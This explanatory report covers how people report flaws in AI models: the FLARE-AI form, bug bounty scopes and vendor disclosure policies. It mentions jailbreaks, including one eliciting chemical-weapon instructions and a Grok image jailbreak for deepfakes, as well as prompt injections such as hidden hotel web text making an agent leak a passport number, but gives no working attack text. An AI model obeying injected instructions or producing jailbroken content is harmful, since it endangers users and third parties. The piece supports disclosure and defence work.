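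One weakness is that the developer writes the card, so it can limit what it is accountable for by promising little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive card for Meta's Llama 2 with a sparse one for a Mistral model, which they consider too incomplete for their process. As a partial remedy, they propose a "common use" clause. Once enough people use a model for some purpose (they don't specify how many), flaws in that use become reportable even if the card never mentioned it. The process also depends on developers agreeing to take part, although its designers did arrange a trial at the DEF CON 32 hacker conference.

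Even without a panel or a new kind of model card, a finder can quote a published promise that the flaw violates, which makes the report harder to dismiss than one that just calls the output bad. Supplying the inputs and outputs as structured data also helps, because the developer can automatically rerun the inputs after each update to check whether the flaw has returned.

### What twelve reporting systems ask for

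According to Carnegie Mellon University, participants at the 2024 workshop where Carlini and McIlvenny spoke called for standard flaw reports, AI disclosure programmes and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws. Longpre and 33 co-authors called for standard reports from third parties in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). FLARE-AI, which has the same lead author, draws on that paper for its broad definition of a flaw and its policy of accepting every kind of flaw.

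Before designing their own form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems, whose forms they looked up between July 2025 and January 2026. The table gives their counts, with ranges where a form shows extra fields depending on earlier answers.

| Reporting system | Total fields | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure | Coordinates with other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
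| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 9–20 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | 10–12 | 8–9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's content report form | 12–15 | 6–9 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 7 | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 23–29 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 28–45 | 18–20 | No | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI systems) | 53 | 15 | No | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | 13–19 | 6 | No | Yes | No |
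| Mozilla's 0DIN (AI bug bounty) | 10 | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database (AIID) | 19 | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC (public incident repository) | 10 | 9 | No | Yes | No |
| OECD reporting framework | 29 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems accept anonymous reports, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. Nine have a route to public disclosure, but that doesn't mean the finder may publish at will, and a company can apply different terms to its other channels. The OECD entry is a framework that some governments use internally and doesn't yet offer a form that the public can fill in, so a finder has 11 systems to choose from.

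A finder reporting to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's Bugcrowd page would have to fill in only 17 or 18 required fields in all. That is probably easier than finding the right form, working out whether the flaw is in scope and recasting the same facts in each organisation's categories. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know that some of these channels existed, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Others asked them where to send a flaw that affected several developers, and the answer was often to fill in several forms.

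All the forms except CERT/CC's and Google's also omit the question of whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Developers and coordinators said they need to know this because it determines how urgently they must act. A finder using a form without this question should put the planned publication date in the description.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were academic researchers (14) and people from AI developers (9). The rest came from incident databases, safety organisations, coordinators, bounty platforms and policy bodies. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had previously found.

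People who file reports wanted a short form, but recipients wanted more detail. Developers asked for session identifiers, to find the relevant logs, and for the reporter's country, which can affect the developers' legal duties. Academics pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may do little harm to one person but a great deal across millions of users, so the form now rates harm to individuals and to society separately. The designers also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the original could read as an admission that the reporter had broken the rules.

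### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form has eight steps and begins with three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the normal process and sends the reporter to specialised authorities.

The other two answers sort the report into one of four types. If harm has already occurred, the report is a security incident when the flaw is open to malicious use and a real-world incident when it is not. If no harm has occurred yet, a flaw that an attacker could use is a vulnerability, and any other flaw is a hazard. Reporters therefore don't need to know these terms.

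The form requires six fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. Contact details are optional, so presumably a pseudonym will do as the identifier. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, and the form hides those that don't apply. For example, questions about an attacker's methods appear only if malicious use is plausible. Once the reporter names a product, the form links to the developer's policies for it. In the last step, it suggests recipients based on the earlier answers.

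The result is a file in JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A developer's program could read the model's name and pass the report to the right team without anyone retyping it. A second version, in JSON-LD, adds links, such as from a model's name to its developer's page about it. Longpre and colleagues describe ways to convert reports into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and AVID use. Reporters can download the file and handle the rest themselves, or choose recipients and have the system send it.

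Structured fields can still mislead. Longpre and colleagues' sample file describes the model-stealing attack on OpenAI and Google. The system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the complete matrices came from ada and babbage, so staff who sorted reports by the system field would start with the wrong model. The file also lists only OpenAI's system as affected, although Google had changed its own service in response to the same research. These errors do no harm in a sample meant to illustrate the format, but in a real report the second would leave a vulnerable developer uninformed.

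### A complete sample report

The report below describes an invented flaw in the pharmacy chatbot from earlier, which overstates the safe dose of a painkiller in Portuguese. Decimals in Portuguese use a comma, and the finder noticed that the chatbot sometimes drops it. The chatbot runs on Developer A's Model A. Asterisks mark the fields that FLARE-AI requires.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter* | Pseudonym "dosecheck", with a working e-mail address |
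| Time* | First seen 4 June 2026, 09:40 UTC; tests completed 9 June |
| System* | Model A, version 4.2, standard mode |
| Access route | Developer A's API with default settings and no added instructions; also the chat window on the pharmacy's website |
| Location | Portugal |
| Type of flaw* | Hazard: no known harm so far, and no attacker involved |
| Description* | When a medicine leaflet gives a maximum single dose of "0,5 g", the model sometimes tells the user that the maximum is 5 g |
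| Expected behaviour | State the maximum dose in the leaflet, or refer the user to a pharmacist |
| Potential policy violation | Developer A's model card lists summarising Portuguese documents as an intended use |
| Impact* | Physical harm to people taking painkillers; severe for an individual, moderate for society |
| How the finder chose the tests | All 100 painkiller leaflets on the pharmacy's website that use a decimal comma, each with four wordings of the question; one new conversation per question |
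| Trials and success rate of the flaw | API: 52 overstated doses in 400 trials (13%). Website: 6 in 50 (12%) |
| Comparison test | The same 400 questions through the API, with decimal points in place of commas: 3 overstated doses (0.75%) |
| Other models tested | Developer B's Model B, version 2: 31 in 400 (about 8%). Developer C's Model C, version 7: 1 in 400 (0.25%) |
| Evidence | All 1,650 questions and answers, including the correct ones, in one data file; session identifiers for each failure |
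| Possible mitigation | Display the leaflet's own dosage line beside the model's answer |
| Disclosure plans | Not yet public; publication planned for 10 July 2026 |
| Recipients | The pharmacy and Developers A and B, all on 10 June 2026 |

With the error rate and the number of trials, the staff can work out how many questions to ask when they try to reproduce the flaw. At a rate of 13%, they need 22 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the 400 answers are independent, the true rate for questions like these probably lies between 10% and 17%. If the report said only "it often gets doses wrong", the staff would not know whether three good answers meant that someone had already repaired the flaw.

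In the comparison test, changing commas to points cuts the failure rate from 13% to under 1%. That would be unlikely if the model simply knew too little about medicines, so the engineers know to look at how it reads numbers. Sending the complete set of answers helps with the statistical objection that Cattell and colleagues anticipated, because a finder who sent only the 52 failures could have picked them out of thousands of good answers. With the full set, the developer can see how the finder selected the cases and repeat the test.

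The website test is much smaller but still worth including because it shows that the flaw reaches customers despite any instructions and filters the pharmacy has added. It also gives the pharmacy a reason to act without waiting for Developer A, for instance by blocking questions about doses.

This amount of detail suits a flaw that attackers can't use. For a jailbreak, the finder might send the method and test data only through a secure channel that the developer has confirmed, and leave them out of copies sent to public databases.

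### When several developers share the flaw

In the sample, Developer B learns of the flaw only because the finder paid for another 400 queries and then sent a second copy of the report. If the finder had reported it only to Developer A, Developer B would probably have heard nothing, since recipients don't normally pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues blame competitive incentives, because a company gains little by helping a rival repair a product.

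Developers may share some information about flaws privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Until they do, a finder can't count on the agreement, and developers outside the forum may get nothing from it.

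The finder can instead notify each recipient directly. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. An eight-hour day would allow about 40 minutes per organisation, which seems plausible, but they don't report timing anyone.

Legal terms can also keep a report from reaching every affected developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both require participants in their bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons to sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that these agreements do not clearly allow a participant to tell a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Both work on finding jailbreaks, so they have a stake in this, but the terms they quote are broad. OpenAI's cover all prompts, completions, findings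 and communications. Anthropic's apply even to jailbreaks the company has already dealt with, unless it gives express consent.

A finder who suspects that a jailbreak works on other models should test them and work out who needs to know before submitting it under a non-disclosure agreement. The finder can also ask the company for written permission to notify other affected vendors. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of its model Fable 5 is open to anyone without a non-disclosure agreement and explicitly allows finders to tell other affected vendors, but it pays nothing and covers only that kind of jailbreak.

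Sending a report also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model would give instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies may avoid acknowledging such reports for fear that a written record could later help someone sue them. A finder can't easily tell whether that fear or an understaffed inbox explains the lack of a reply, but in either case should ask for an acknowledgement from a named person and try another route if none comes within a week or so.

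FLARE-AI is designed to remove most of the repeated work. When a reporter marks a model as affected, the system adds its developer to the list of recipients, along with suitable coordinators and databases. But the reporter has to know which models to mark. In the sample report, marking Model A would add Developer A, but adding Developer B would depend on the finder's extra test. Some of the academics consulted were unsure whether to select every affected model one by one, and suggested adding a way to mark a flaw as widespread.

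A coordinator can check whether a flaw found in one model also affects other vendors' models. McIlvenny, who advised the FLARE-AI project, told Carnegie Mellon University that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking every vendor for the same weakness. FLARE-AI is linked to CERT/CC through a platform called VINCE, and CERT/CC could do that check for a transferable jailbreak. It is less clear that CERT/CC would take on the dosage error, since no attacker is involved and its own form is for vulnerabilities.

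Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade each jailbreak by a common standard and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would have a limited time to respond, after which the finder could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the participating companies. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how often jailbreaks are found and how long fixes take. This goes well beyond FLARE-AI, which delivers reports but leaves recipients to judge them. The clearinghouse would need money, expert staff and the cooperation of companies that currently grade their own flaws.

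### Burden, leaks and weak reports

A standard form could discourage people from reporting if it asks for too much. The security researchers consulted for FLARE-AI worried about this, and requiring only six fields is a reasonable response. However, because the statistical details are optional, someone can submit a valid report without saying how many times they tried or how often the flaw appeared. The recipient can usually write back and ask, unless the reporter has withheld contact details, in which case the staff may have no way to reproduce the flaw. It makes sense to keep anonymity as an option because it protects people who fear retaliation, but anonymous reporters should take extra care over the optional fields.

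A system that handles everyone's reports would also attract attackers looking for unrepaired flaws. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that FLARE-AI reduces it by not storing reports centrally. That removes the most obvious target, but their technical appendix also describes an interface that would let recipients search, retrieve and bulk-export reports, which would be hard to provide unless someone stores them. Longpre and colleagues also plan to encrypt communications and to give incident databases only the public information, while developers get the full technical details. Even without a central store, a jailbreak sent to 12 organisations could leak from any one of them, especially the least careful.

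Weak reports may be the bigger problem. El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, an Argentine news report on the launch, mentions specialists' concern about filtering out irrelevant submissions and finding bodies with enough authority to validate cases. Easy distribution makes the filtering problem worse. If a worthless report takes 15 minutes to reject, sending it to one developer wastes 15 minutes of staff time, while sending it to 12 recipients wastes three hours and takes the sender hardly any longer.

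Duplicate reports make more work for recipients. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that people could flood the system with reports of the same flaw in slightly different words, and suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of their exact text. Such software could wrongly merge reports of jailbreaks, because two similar prompts may work for different reasons. If their reports are merged, recipients could miss that a fix stops only one of them.

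The best defence is probably to test claims automatically before a person reads them. Cattell and colleagues wanted any system for flaw disclosure to do this, using the inputs and outputs in the report. A program could ask Model A the 400 dosage questions overnight and compare the error rate with the finder's 13%. Automatic testing would work less well for the companion chatbot that isolates its users over weeks of conversation, because there is no short input to rerun and no simple test for a bad answer. Someone would still have to read those reports, and a strict automatic filter might discard them.

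A shared format may suit some recipients better than others. Large companies have the resources to connect their systems to machine-readable reports, while small developers may continue to work from e-mail. The categories also reflect the people who chose them, who consulted mainly North American and European organisations. These seem like reasons to keep revising the shared form rather than keep a dozen incompatible ones, and the designers have made revision easier by publishing the code.

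### Adoption since the launch

Nobody has yet shown that FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or gets flaws repaired sooner. Longpre and colleagues presented the system at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and list its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination as questions for future research. Their evidence so far comes from sessions in which security researchers tried early versions. The team corrected practical problems found in those sessions, such as confusing terms and no way to answer "unknown", but the sessions could not show whether busy people would choose to use the form or whether developers would respond to it.

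In the launch post of 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues call the site a demo that delivers reports to only a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. For other recipients, it produces a file and a list of where to send it. The paper might suggest more complete delivery, since it describes a choice of dozens of recipients and says that several organisations have committed to connect their systems. Of the early connections, the one to CERT/CC matters most, because its staff can pass a report on to vendors that have not signed up.

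In early August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave said FLARE-AI was still at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to engage. New rules might push developers to engage. El Destape reports that a US bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for reporting AI flaws and maintain a central database. For now, a finder who uses FLARE-AI should check which of the chosen organisations will receive the report and send the file to the rest manually.

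## Deciding what a bug bounty covers

A developer decides in advance which flaws its bounty will pay for, so even a well-documented report to the right developer may earn the finder nothing. Like software companies, most large AI developers pay for flaws that let an attacker steal data or take over someone's account. Their public bounties mostly don't pay for flaws in what a model writes, such as biased advice, invented facts or the forbidden instructions that a jailbreak produces.

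### OpenAI's two public bounties

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reports that hundreds of people signed up and that they found 14 flaws within 24 hours. In July 2024, the bounty's rules on the hosting platform Bugcrowd put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. A jailbreak that got ChatGPT to explain how to make a weapon would therefore earn nothing, but a prompt that exposed another customer's conversations could qualify.

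OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its bug bounty because, it said, they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Addressing them often takes substantial research, so OpenAI asked finders to report them through a separate, unpaid form, and its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. Unlike the Bugcrowd page, the form has no route to public disclosure, so a finder whose flaw is out of scope may lose that route as well as the payment.

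On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that create a risk of abuse or harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The program mainly covers agents, which are products in which a model acts for the user, for example by browsing the web. OpenAI will pay if an attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of agents carrying out forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and of other harmful actions if the finder can show that the harm is plausible and material.

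The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about how its models reason, and ways to evade bans or defeat the controls that keep bots out. Flaws that give users data or features they have no permission to use belong in the older security bounty.

General jailbreaks remain out of scope for OpenAI's bug bounty. OpenAI's examples are a jailbreak that makes a model use rude language and one that returns information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI runs private bounties for some more dangerous kinds of jailbreak, and in July 2026 it raised the reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000.

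The public programme has one exception, under which OpenAI may pay for an unlisted flaw, case by case, if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and the finder can identify "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The older rules treated all model behaviour as lacking a discrete fix, but a finder can now argue that a particular flaw has one.

The 50% requirement saves triage staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce, but it is a poor measure of danger. A malicious e-mail that hijacks an agent on 20% of attempts would fail OpenAI's test, yet an attacker who sent it to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail could expect about 200 successes. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't specify how many attempts a finder must make to establish the rate.

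The Safety Bug Bounty pays up to $7,500, as Quinn reported at its launch. The security bounty pays far more. OpenAI raised its maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*, and increased its payments again in November 2026. The November increase covers only the security bounty. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, gives the details:

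- A critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base bounty of up to $30,000.
- An exceptional critical finding can still earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with the new bonuses for report quality and loyalty.
- The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average.
- OpenAI will apply the new ranges to reports it has not yet paid for, and will top up bounties it awarded in the previous 30 days.

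If the safety maximum is still $7,500, the top security payout is now about 23 times as large, up from 13 times in March. Some gap is reasonable, since a critical security flaw could expose millions of accounts. But a researcher who can do both safety and security work now has a strong financial reason to look for ordinary security flaws.

### The rules at five other developers

The table compares the public bounties of five other developers. Meta's row is based on a comparison from July 2025, and xAI's is based on a contact file that expired in June 2026.

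| Developer | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Harmful content | Bias | Hallucination | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Only if it harms a victim, for example by changing or leaking their data | No | No; use product feedback | No; use product feedback | No; use product feedback | $20,000, or $30,000 for outstanding reports |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Only if it affects the security of someone other than the attacker | No, unless they affect another user's security | No, but Microsoft may investigate | No, but Microsoft may investigate | No | $30,000 |
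| Anthropic | Unclear; the bounty is for infrastructure and code | No; use a separate e-mail address | No; use a separate e-mail address | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| Meta | Only as a privacy or security issue | No | No | No | No | Unconfirmed |
| xAI | Use the safety e-mail address | Use the safety e-mail address | Use the safety e-mail address | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the exclusions of the AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which Google launched in October 2025. But NoypiGeeks reports that one of Google's own examples of a qualifying flaw is a prompt injection that makes a Google Home device unlock the user's front door. The two accounts are consistent if Google judges a report by what the attack does to a victim, and so treats an injection as a content issue when it only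 changes the model's answer but as an attack on the user when it opens a door.

Google's reward also depends on the product. According to SecurityWeek, an attack that modifies a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product such as Search or the Gemini apps, and up to $15,000 in a standard product such as AI Studio. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum for outstanding reports at $30,000.

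Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered AI flaws before the new programme. Extracting training data qualified only if the data was sensitive and non-public, and stealing a model only if the attacker recovered the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. That wording leaves it unclear whether Google would have paid for the 2024 model-stealing attack, which recovered only part of the weights.

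Microsoft's Copilot Bounty Program pays between $250 and $30,000. Microsoft started in October 2023 by offering up to $15,000 for flaws in Bing's AI features. A related bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot ran for a month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event.

Microsoft rates prompt injections by their consequences. An injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops to "important". The bounty pays up to $8,000 for flaws of this type and up to $30,000 for code injection. When a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays only the highest award.

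Microsoft accepts content reports through the same portal, under the label "AI derived harm". The categories include hate speech, self-harm, weapons and fairness. Staff consider how detailed the model's answer was and whether the information was already available. They decide whether to investigate but assign no severity rating, and Microsoft doesn't normally pay a bounty for these reports. Microsoft doesn't count leaks of a system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its model, as vulnerabilities, but OpenAI will pay for outputs that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning.

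Microsoft also tells finders to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, whose public bounties exclude general jailbreaks. A finder who jailbreaks Copilot through the underlying OpenAI model could therefore receive nothing from either company. Microsoft has started to close this kind of gap for conventional flaws. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft will now pay for any critical flaw that affects its online services, even in third-party code, if no other bounty covers it. A jailbreak that only produces bad content probably wouldn't qualify, because Microsoft gives content issues no severity rating.

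Anthropic limits its main bounty to infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and asks finders to report these to a separate e-mail address with enough detail to replicate them. Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme in May 2026 and directed reporters to this bounty instead (Anthropic, 2026). The company pays for universal jailbreaks through a separate programme, which paid up to $25,000 according to a July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI developers' safety practices. According to the same comparison, Meta's bounties cover only privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data.

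xAI sent security reports to its bounty on HackerOne and told finders to e-mail its safety team about prompt injection and jailbreaks, the same team from which Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply. Finders can also try a third party. Mozilla's 0DIN accepts jailbreaks of other companies' models, with exclusions for particular models. For Grok 4, for instance, it doesn't accept jailbreaks that concern illicit substances or copyright.

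### What 264 vendors accept

These developers are unusual in having detailed rules for AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* and found that only 18% mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. The paper, part of USENIX Security 2026, revises *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, and some of its counts differ from the original's. Its new title comes from Google's old abuse rules, in which Google argued that a feature open to abuse often needs protection against large-scale misuse and shouldn't simply be switched off.

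Piao and colleagues took their vendors from lists by Gartner, a market research company, in nine categories ranging from model providers to data-science platforms. They searched bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files, where websites publish their security contacts, for each vendor's policy, and collected 168 documents. Two researchers independently labelled a sample of 100 AI-related passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of them then labelled the rest. The team also compared current policies with archived copies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and 2025.

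Of the 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had an unpaid disclosure programme, and the remaining 21 vendors offered only a contact address or something similar. Model providers did better than average, with about half mentioning AI and only 8% having no channel. Piao and colleagues then sorted the vendors by their stance on AI flaws.

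| Posture | Vendors | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | 9 actively invite AI reports, 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing rules, and 8 offer a separate, unpaid channel |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | They accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their policies for AI |
| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no reporting channel, and 7 refuse AI reports |

The "restrictive" label makes vendors look more hostile to AI reports than they are. Only seven, including Tripadvisor, refuse them, and many of the others may be young companies with no policy at all. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor's policy doesn't mention them, for example, but the company has patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its coding agent. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper counts 48 vendors that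 mention AI, but the 46 proactive vendors and the 7 that refuse AI reports add up to 53.

The study also counted how often policies placed each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
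| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, so a few policy changes could change this pattern. Still, vendors seem more willing to accept a flaw when they describe it by the security damage it does, such as exposing data, than by a technique such as jailbreaking. The same attack can fit both descriptions, so a finder whose prompt injection exposes customer records should mention the exposed records in the report's title.

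Eight vendors in the study justified their exclusions by citing a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, five cited poor reproducibility and four considered the risk low. Only two argued that they couldn't patch the flaw. One of them was OpenAI, which is why the argument that model flaws have no discrete fix is prominent.

Vendors that pay for AI flaws usually pay at least as much for them as for other flaws. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties that published rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its maximum for a conventional one.

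Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, all involving vendors in their sample, to see whether the policies match the harms that people report. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such flaws. Papers from four major security conferences between 2020 and 2024 were closer in subject to the policies than to the incidents. Over half dealt with technical subjects such as adversarial examples (inputs crafted to cause errors), poisoned training data and model extraction.

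This doesn't show that content flaws cause 41% of the harm, because the database depends heavily on news coverage and public submissions. A chatbot that invents a scandal is more likely to make the news than a data leak that a vendor quietly repairs. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They don't argue that bounties should cover content, but they recommend that vendors at least track safety problems through dedicated channels and share data with outside researchers.

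The study also concludes that policies lag behind research. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor listed such attacks as in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The lag looks much shorter for flaws in language models, partly because the paper dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to 2020. That date seems doubtful, because the paper gives the month as March in one place and June in another, and the term "prompt injection" came into general use only in 2022. A late change of policy doesn't prove that a vendor was ignoring reports, since its general rules may already have covered them.

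### Whether the exclusions make sense

Google gives the fullest defence of excluding jailbreaks in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, a 2024 review of its first year of paying for reports of flaws in generative AI. It argues that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, that duplicates are hard to identify, and that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session. By the time of the review, Google had received over 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to add a mitigation, similar to the rate across Google's other bounties.

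A company could pay for jailbreaks indefinitely and still have a model that the next determined user can break, which is a real problem for a bounty meant to fix each one. The success rate of Google's first year isn't evidence against this objection, because jailbreaks were out of scope. But a developer can learn from a jailbreak without eliminating the whole class. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is meant, among other things, to continuously assess the company's safeguards and test whether its monitoring can detect vulnerabilities. If jailbreaks become harder to find after an update, the developer has some evidence that the update helped, even though some jailbreaks surely remain.

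Duplicates are harder to handle. If a developer pays $500 for every working jailbreak, a finder could use a script to produce 200 rewordings of one idea and collect $100,000. Paying only the first reporter, as Google does for other flaws, requires a rule for deciding when two jailbreaks are the same. Software engineers can often trace two reports to the same faulty code, but a model has no equivalent line of code that would show two jailbreaks share a cause.

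A developer could treat two jailbreaks as duplicates if a single mitigation stops both. This test would be fairly objective, but nobody could apply it until the mitigation existed, and a finder's payment would depend on how broad the developer had made the mitigation. Paying only for universal jailbreaks avoids much of the difficulty of judging duplicates because there should be far fewer of them. This is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks in separate programmes while excluding ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties.

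Bounties for conventional software also attract large numbers of poor reports. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) describes how AI tools have caused a surge of submissions to the Android and Chrome bounties, many of them low in quality or about bugs that can't be exploited in practice. Google kept paying for Android and Chrome bugs but changed its criteria to reward quality and real-world impact. A developer could do the same for jailbreaks by requiring stronger evidence.

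The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session fails when the output can harm someone else, though it holds for a user who tricks a chatbot into swearing. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported on a jailbreak of xAI's image generator that researchers at the security company Mindgard had found. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios that people could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of a real person, who would be a victim without ever having opened Grok. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, but Mindgard said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

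Severity is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because developers already make many of the judgements needed to rate it. Bugcrowd assigns priority levels to some AI flaws. It rates excessive agency, in which a model has more permissions or autonomy than its makers intended, as P2, the second-highest of five levels. Under its old abuse rules, Google rated attacks by their likely impact and probability, and offered up to $13,337 when both were high. OpenAI makes a rough severity judgement when it excludes answers that anyone could find with a search engine. These methods would need adapting for content.

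Google also objects to bounties as the channel for reporting content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, say finders should use the feedback button in the product instead, because it captures the model version and the user's context. Those details are worth collecting, but a bounty can collect them too, so this is a weak reason not to pay. For example, Microsoft asks its bounty reporters to include a conversation ID, which they get by typing a short command into the chat.

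Some companies exclude content flaws by definition. Red Hat, a software company, classes unexpected behaviour outside a model's documented intent and scope as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability, if it doesn't affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Cattell and colleagues use almost the same wording to define a flaw that developers should accept. A security team can reasonably limit itself to security, but the company still needs someone to handle other flaws. The distinction also affects which flaws get CVE numbers, because the OpenAI (2025) policy on assigning them covers technical vulnerabilities that could compromise the same three properties.

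Piao and colleagues offer a comparison that favours exclusion. Nobody expects the makers of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive message. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that tidies up a rude e-mail, because the user could have sent the e-mail anyway. It is much less convincing when the model lets the user do something they couldn't do before, such as make a realistic fake photograph or understand a dangerous technical procedure.

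There is a good case for excluding crude language and isolated factual errors, because they are endless, often harmless and hard to tell apart. The case is weak for jailbreaks that could seriously harm people outside the conversation, and developers' own private bounties suggest that paying for these can work. Bias is in between, because one unfair answer proves little but a finder can measure a difference across hundreds of matched questions. The travel company Skyscanner already gives bounty hunters an example query for bias testing, so at least one vendor thinks outsiders can usefully do this.

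### Five reports under two sets of rules

The following hypothetical flaws show how much the wording of a scope matters. Each appears in both an OpenAI product and Microsoft's Copilot. The outcomes are based on likely readings of the public rules, and both companies keep some discretion.

| Report | OpenAI's public bounties | Microsoft's Copilot bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text on a hotel's web page makes an agent send the user's passport number to the hotel, in 70% of attempts | In scope as a hijacked agent | In scope; critical or important, depending on whether the user has to click |
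| The same attack works in 20% of attempts | Out of scope, because it works less than half the time | Probably in scope if staff can reproduce it |
| A jailbreak produces sexual images of a real person | Out of scope as a jailbreak, unless OpenAI makes an exception | No bounty, but Microsoft may investigate it as sexual content |
| In 1,000 paired tests, the assistant suggests lower-paid jobs to applicants with foreign-sounding names | Probably out of scope, for lack of a discrete fix | No bounty, but Microsoft may investigate it as a fairness problem |
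| The assistant misreads decimal commas in Portuguese leaflets and overstates a safe dose | Possibly in scope under the exception | No bounty, and no content category clearly fits |

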